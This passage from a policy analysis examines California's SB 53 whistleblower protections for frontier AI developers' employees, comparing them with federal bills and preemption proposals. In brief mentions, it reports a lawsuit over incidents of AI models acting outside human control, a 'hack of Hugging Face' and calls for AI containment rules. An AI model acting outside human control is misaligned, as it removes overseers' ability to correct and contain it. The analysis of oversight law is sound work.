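Section 98.6 protects conduct described in Chapter 5 of the relevant part of the Labor Code, which contains section 1102.5. It does not name Chapter 5.1, the new chapter that contains SB 53's whistleblower sections. The evaluator could still plausibly argue that she is protected, because section 98.6 also forbids retaliation for exercising "any rights afforded them". The Department of Industrial Relations summarises this as any rights under the Labor Code, which would include hers. The company would answer, also plausibly, that the Legislature would not have needed to name Chapter 5 if the phrase covered every such right.

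Her position would be stronger if she had also reported a violation of the Transparency Act, such as a breach of the company's safety framework. The table shows the difference for a covered employee.

| | Reports only a danger that breaks no law | Also reports a Transparency Act violation |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing-factor test, injunction and attorney's fees | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty of up to $10,000 | Arguable, under section 98.6 | Yes, under section 1102.5 |
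| 90-day presumption | Arguable | Probably, through section 98.6 |
| Protection if the employer only suspects a report | Not stated | Yes |
| Protection for a relative who works for the same employer | Not stated | Yes |

Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets, while section 1107.1 has no such exception. This could matter most for employees outside the covered group, who can rely only on section 1102.5, because evidence that an AI company broke its safety framework may well include confidential technical details.

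A large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it misleads the public about its framework, breaks the framework or fails to report a critical safety incident. If it dismisses the employee who exposed the violation, however, the penalty under section 1102.5 is at most $10,000, or 0.002 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The Institute for Law & AI calls this sum meagre. It is a small fine, but a lawsuit could cost the company much more, especially if a court included the employee's lost equity in the damages.

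The $1 million maximum penalty covers only violations of the Transparency Act by large frontier developers, so it does not apply to retaliation or to a missing notice or reporting channel. Employees of smaller frontier developers may report violations of the act, but the act sets no penalty for those developers.

### What happens to a report to the state

If the evaluator calls the Attorney General's hotline instead of telling her manager, the Attorney General must refer the call to "the appropriate government authority" for review, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*. The duty of confidentiality during the initial review covers both her name and her employer's. The Attorney General may also send her report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. When doing so, the Attorney General must consider trade secrets, public safety, the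 developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the employee's identity. The exemption from the public records law does not control what each agency does with its copy.

The law expressly protects employees' confidentiality in the Attorney General's yearly summary, due from 1 January 2027, and requires the information to be anonymised and combined. The summary only has to cover reports from covered employees, so it may leave out a violation that an accountant reports under section 1102.5.

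It is much less clear who could act on the evaluator's warning. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that violates the Transparency Act, but the evaluator's company has broken no law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene without a legal violation, the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. Officials could still check whether the company had followed its framework, warn other agencies or ask legislators to act. But if the company had complied and refused to delay the model, SB 53 would give them no power to stop the release.

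### Company policies in 2026

Companies do not have to publish their reporting policies, and few have. OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The version that OpenAI (2026) published on 12 January applies to contractors as well as employees, and lets them report anonymously and receive replies through an "Integrity Line". It says staff may report to outside authorities without informing the company, and lists the Attorney General's hotline for reporting "potentially catastrophic safety issues".

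AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company, but found no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a yearly notice of rights. (A company can display a notice instead of giving one each year.) The gap on updates is wider than AIWI suggests. OpenAI's promise of an update within 30 days appears in the policy's section on misconduct. For "AI Safety Concerns", the category that best fits a danger that breaks no law, the company promises only to tell an anonymous reporter when its review has ended, and says this review is not a formal investigation. OpenAI may do more in practice, or have separate procedures for SB 53, but employees cannot tell from the policy.

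AIWI also noted that OpenAI does not limit the anonymous channel to certain staff. A company can open a channel to everyone without conceding that everyone could sue under section 1107.1, so AIWI reads too much into this when it suggests that OpenAI might regard all employees as covered. A more certain benefit of the open channel is that OpenAI would find it harder to guess who sent a report.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Staff can report anonymously through an outside system to the executive responsible for the framework, or to Anthropic's president if the report is about that executive. Separate, unpublished policies covered other misconduct. AIWI praised Anthropic as the first company to publish its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, although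 Anthropic published it only about two weeks before SB 53 took effect.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no such policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI. An unpublished policy is not necessarily bad. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average score of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The scores predate OpenAI's revision, and even the top three were low on a scale where single items could earn 10.

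### Claims, enforcement and amendments

No lawsuit or enforcement action under section 1107.1 appears to be public as of early December 2026. The closest case may be one reported in Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The engineer sued in a California state court, claiming that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot, Grok. It is unclear whether he relies on section 1107.1. If he does, he will have to show that he was a covered employee and that at least one of his warnings concerned a catastrophic risk or a Transparency Act violation, not just bias.

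Employees may have used the law without the public knowing, because internal reports and hotline calls are confidential and companies can settle disputes before anyone files a lawsuit. The Attorney General's first yearly report may give a better idea of whether they have.

Outsiders have made the public accusations so far. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI denied. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies over incidents in which AI models acted outside human control. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on a general business law that covers unfair as well as unlawful practices. The Attorney General can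 also sue under that law, so the case may help show whether the state could act on some dangers that the Transparency Act does not forbid.

California does not appear to have amended the whistleblower sections in its 2026 session. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported on 22 August that OpenAI had asked for a stronger act, with little more than a week left in the session. The Governor of California's summary of new laws, published on 30 September in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), mentions no change to SB 53.

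SB 947, one of the bills Newsom signed, could still help whistleblowers. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), it forbids employers from using automated systems to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then punishing them for it. For example, an AI company could not have a model search staff messages for likely whistleblowers and then fire the people it identified.

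### A shield against layoffs?

*More on SB 53*, a blog post published before the bill passed, made the most detailed criticism from the employers' side. It argued that the injunction rules create a "layoff shield". An employee who expects to lose their job could file a weak whistleblower claim, meet the low "reasonable cause" standard and keep the job for months, which would put the company under heavy pressure to settle. The post proposed that employees have to show an initial link between the report and the dismissal, that courts might require a bond, and that companies get a faster appeal.

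To get an injunction under SB 53, an employee must show reasonable cause to believe that the developer retaliated against them for a protected report. This limits the use of injunctions to block layoffs, since the employee must have made a report and have some evidence that it led to the dismissal. A post from the Institute for Law & AI notes that employees who report lawbreaking under section 1102.5 can seek similar injunctions, but it gives no example of anyone using one to block a layoff. The post's proposal for a faster appeal is more persuasive, because a mistaken order could force a company to keep someone in a sensitive security job for the length of a lawsuit, and an ordinary appeal would not suspend the order.

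The post's second complaint was that quarterly reports to directors would be a "goldmine" for lawyers. Shareholders who sue after an accident could use them to show that the board knew of a danger and did nothing. Companies might respond with careful paperwork instead of better safety. This risk is real because SB 53 does not shield the reports from use in other lawsuits, but a record of what directors knew also makes a warning hard to ignore. The post suggested sending reports to an audit or ethics committee and only serious matters to the full board. That would spare directors trivial complaints, but it would let a few people decide which warnings the rest of the board sees.

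Supporters argue that the protections also benefit companies. AIWI says good internal reporting catches problems before they become crises. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on the draft of California's expert report, adds that a secure government hotline makes trade secrets less likely to leak to competitors. Employees who can report safely to the government have less reason to go to a journalist.

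## How do the federal bills compare, and could they displace California's law?

California's whistleblower sections apply to a handful of companies, while a bill in Congress would apply to almost every US employer that uses AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill with two other Republicans and three Democrats on 15 May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, lead the matching House bill, H.R. 3460.

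### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, 2025) covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no computing or revenue threshold. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, so both OpenAI and a hospital with a diagnostic model qualify.

These people could report two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire an AI system at or beyond the state of the art. An "AI violation" is either an AI-related breach of federal law or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

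They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. It is enough to believe reasonably that the conduct is a violation or vulnerability. (Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, describes the test as good faith, which is easier to meet than the one in the bill.)

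Someone who suffers retaliation would proceed as follows:

1. They file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. The bill borrows the procedure of the aviation whistleblower law, which allows 90 days from the retaliation.
2. The Labor Department investigates. Under the aviation procedure, if it finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, it can order the employer to take the worker back while the case continues.
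3. If the department has issued no final decision after 180 days, and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith, the worker can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.
4. A worker who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

The bill also sets time limits of three, six and ten years, but these apply only to the lawsuit. A worker must file a complaint before suing, and one who waits six months to file it could lose any claim under the bill.

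No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker into private arbitration first.

### The "substantial and specific danger" standard

The phrase comes from the law that protects federal government employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), which concerned police staffing and road safety, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The standard has no minimum number of casualties. SB 53 uses nearly the same words, "specific and substantial danger", but also requires the danger to result from a catastrophic risk.

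*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an employee who foresaw OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face and warned the government. That employee would probably fall short of California's threshold but could have a good case under the federal standard. But the article overstates the contrast because it leaves out reports of Transparency Act violations, which have no threshold.

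The federal bill has a different weakness: it covers a danger only if there has also been a failure to respond to it appropriately. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) say in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), that no other federal whistleblower law contains this element. They warn that employees would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response, and that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

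The first warning is somewhat exaggerated, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief in the failure. But the wording creates a problem for whoever discovers a danger first. If an engineer finds one in the morning and calls a regulator that afternoon, the company has not yet had a chance to respond badly. Read literally, the bill protects her only once she has reason to think the company is mishandling the danger.

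### The two laws compared

| | SB 53's whistleblower sections | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| People | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Employers | Frontier developers | Any employer in commerce |
| What they may report | Dangers from catastrophic risk; Transparency Act violations | AI-related breaches of federal law; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could expose advanced AI to theft |
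| Recipients outside the company | California's Attorney General; federal authorities | Regulators; law enforcement; the Attorney General; Congress |
| Recipients inside the company | People with authority over the employee; covered employees with authority to investigate or correct | Supervisors; anyone the worker reasonably believes has authority to act |
| Belief | Reasonable cause to believe | Reasonable belief |
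| Burden of proof | Report was a contributing factor; employer must then rebut by clear and convincing evidence | Same |
| First step | Court | Labor Department |
| Remedies | Injunction, attorney's fees, and remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal costs |
| Forced arbitration | No rule | Barred |
| Anonymous internal channel | Required at large frontier developers | Not required |
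| Notice of rights | Required | Not required |

The federal bill is stronger on who may report and how much a successful employee receives. It also covers national security, which section 1107.1 does not mention. California's law is stronger before any retaliation occurs, because it requires notices and bars contracts that silence employees. It also lets employees seek an injunction immediately. Under the federal bill, the Labor Department could order early reinstatement, though that would depend on how quickly it investigates. Gitau and colleagues overlook this power when they say the bill offers relief only to people who have already won.

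California's law is also stronger when a company breaks its own safety commitments. In California, any employee can already report a large frontier developer for breaking its published framework. Under the federal bill, the same breach is an "AI violation" only if it also breaks federal law or leaves a substantial danger without a proper response. Luskin wants the federal bill to cover companies that ignore their own safety procedures, and cites OpenAI's reportedly rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024.

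### The four cases under the federal bill

A safety evaluator who discovers that a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a covered individual under the bill, and the danger is serious enough to qualify. Her protection depends on how the company responds. She has a strong case if managers have seen her results and still plan to release the model without safeguards. If she calls the government before telling anyone at the company, the company will say it had not failed to act. She would also be safer calling a federal agency than California's hotline, because although the bill does not limit "law enforcement agency" to federal ones, Gitau and colleagues think it needs an amendment to cover state officials.

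The marketing employee would gain the most from the federal bill. California doesn't protect her for reporting a danger that breaks no law, but the federal bill would, whatever her job title. She would need a reasonable basis for her belief, so seeing the test results would help her more than hearing about them secondhand. If her manager asks her to publish a false safety claim, California's section 1102.5 still offers clearer protection, because the only legal violations the federal bill covers are breaches of federal law.

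An outside tester is covered if the AI company pays him directly, and the company could not end his contract in retaliation for his report. But many testers work for evaluation organisations. According to Gitau and colleagues, these testers would not be protected against retaliation by the AI company, which does not employ them and might not even pay their organisation.

Like SB 53, the federal bill does not protect an evaluator who takes her results to a journalist.

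### Proposed changes and employers' objections

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to remove the words about an appropriate response. Their other main proposals are:

- Cover violations of state AI laws, including SB 53, and reports to state officials.
- Cover people who have access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, such as outside evaluators.
- Protect people who help a colleague report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.
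- Count equity as part of double back pay.
- Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report, and let courts grant early injunctions.
- Forbid agreements that discourage reports, and protect workers whose visas depend on their employer.
- Protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent.
- Fine organisations up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue per violation, and make deliberate retaliation a crime.

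The equity proposal concerns a large part of engineers' pay. At Anthropic, median pay for engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity, according to self-reported figures. Courts disagree about whether a dismissed worker can recover unvested shares, so double back pay might leave out about half of what an engineer had lost.

The 90-day presumption would help in disputes where the employer and employee give different reasons for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under the presumption, the company would have to produce its evidence first, though this would not settle who was right.

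Gitau and colleagues say that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. But federal employees already have some protection when they speak to the press, and the police chief in the *Chambers* case had spoken to The Washington Post. Protecting public disclosure would be a much bigger change for private companies.

The proposed fine is hard to defend in a bill that covers every employer. A retailer with revenue of $600 billion could owe $6 billion for mistreating one worker who reported a problem with its scheduling software. The fine would make more sense if it applied only to frontier developers.

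Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, warned in June 2025 that the bill could cover all companies that use AI tools, and that they might face complaints about biased algorithms, weak safeguards or "other subjective concerns". The firm is right that the bill is broad. It excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors, but would still cover most business systems. The firm's worry about subjectivity is weaker, because a worker who complains of bias would need reason to believe that the bias broke federal law or posed a substantial and specific danger.

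### The 2026 proposals

Grassley and Coons tried a faster route in June 2026 with Senate amendment 6115 to S. 4784, the annual defence authorisation bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Sayidali and colleagues call the amendment's protections nearly identical to those of S. 1792. They also say it improves on that bill by adding contractors, but S. 1792 already names independent contractors.

The Senate ordered the amendment and more than 200 others filed that day "to lie on the table", which means that senators could call them up later. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) lists autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' capabilities among the subjects in the committee versions of the defence bill, but does not list whistleblowers. Grassley and Coons therefore probably needed a floor vote or a place in the final negotiations.

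Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger proposal on 4 June. Section 113 of their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), copies most of S. 1792, including double back pay and the ban on forced arbitration. It drops the coverage of security vulnerabilities, however, and defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law.

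Section 113 covers reports of dangers that break no law only through a cross-reference. It protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the statute for federal employees, which includes reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A company could argue that its engineers cannot make a disclosure under a statute that covers only government staff. The engineers could reply that the cross-reference would otherwise have no effect. If they won, they would have broader protection than under S. 1792, with no need to show that the company had failed to respond. Congress could avoid the dispute by writing the danger standard into section 113.

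In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from this draft. It proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for new language on containing AI models and for a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The Act's effect on whistleblowers depends on which parts of the draft it keeps. Keeping only Section 113 would add federal protection to California's, but keeping only the preemption clause could weaken California's protection without replacing it.

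Another bill doesn't mention AI but could help workers at AI companies that sell to the Pentagon. Federal law already protects employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In May 2026 the Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026*, which would extend the defence-contractor version of this protection from employees to "protected individuals".

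### Which proposals would override SB 53?

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law if Congress says so or if the two conflict. S. 1792 contains no preemption clause, and a company can easily obey both it and SB 53, so California's sections would almost certainly stand. A worker covered by both could use whichever law served them better. The same should be true of amendment 6115 if it is as similar to S. 1792 as Sayidali and colleagues say.

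By contrast, Section 121 of the Great American AI Act would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. It would exempt laws of general applicability and laws about what happens after a model is deployed.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a document from Trahan's office saying the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The document lists whistleblower protection among the standards that belong at the federal level. This suggests the sponsors expected the draft to replace California's whistleblower sections along with the Transparency Act, though the wording of section 121 is less clear.

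California could argue that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not the development of models. A company could answer that section 1107.1 is not a law of general applicability because it applies only to frontier developers, which the law defines by the models they train. The result might also depend on timing, since a warning about a model in training would be more exposed to preemption than the same warning after the model's release.

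Section 1102.5 would survive because it is a general law. But if the Transparency Act were unenforceable, employees outside the safety team could no longer use Section 1102.5 to report violations of the Act's state AI duties. Section 113 would instead protect reports of violations of the draft's new federal duties.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told Roll Call that the draft turns the current floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". His description fits the preemption clause better than the whistleblower section, which would protect contractors and marketing staff whom California's law leaves out. But employees whom California already covers could end up worse off, because they might lose their clear protection for reporting dangers that break no law and have to rely on the disputed cross-reference instead.

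### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. He told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify them. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states with such laws, and asked officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt them.

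The order can direct federal agencies, but a president has no power to repeal or suspend a state law such as SB 53. A court could strike the law down, or Congress could override it. A federal agency could also displace parts of it by regulation, but only if Congress had already given the agency that power.

The whistleblower sections are harder to challenge in court than the Transparency Act. A company can argue that forcing it to publish safety documents violates its freedom of speech, but it would have more trouble arguing that it has a constitutional right to fire an employee for contacting the Attorney General.

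### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these AI proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. As of mid-June, more than a year after Grassley introduced S. 1792, the bill had not moved past its referral to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The House version went to the Education and Workforce Committee. The Great American AI Act was a draft for comment, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups within two weeks of its release.

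The defence bill is the most likely way for whistleblower terms to pass this year, since Congress usually finishes it in December. It still seemed open to changes in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to add rules on military AI. Amendment 6115 will have no effect unless its terms are in the final text.

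Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it gets a new number and has to go through committee again. This applies even to a bill that one chamber has passed, so the Senate will have to vote again on the defence contractor bill if it does not become law by then.
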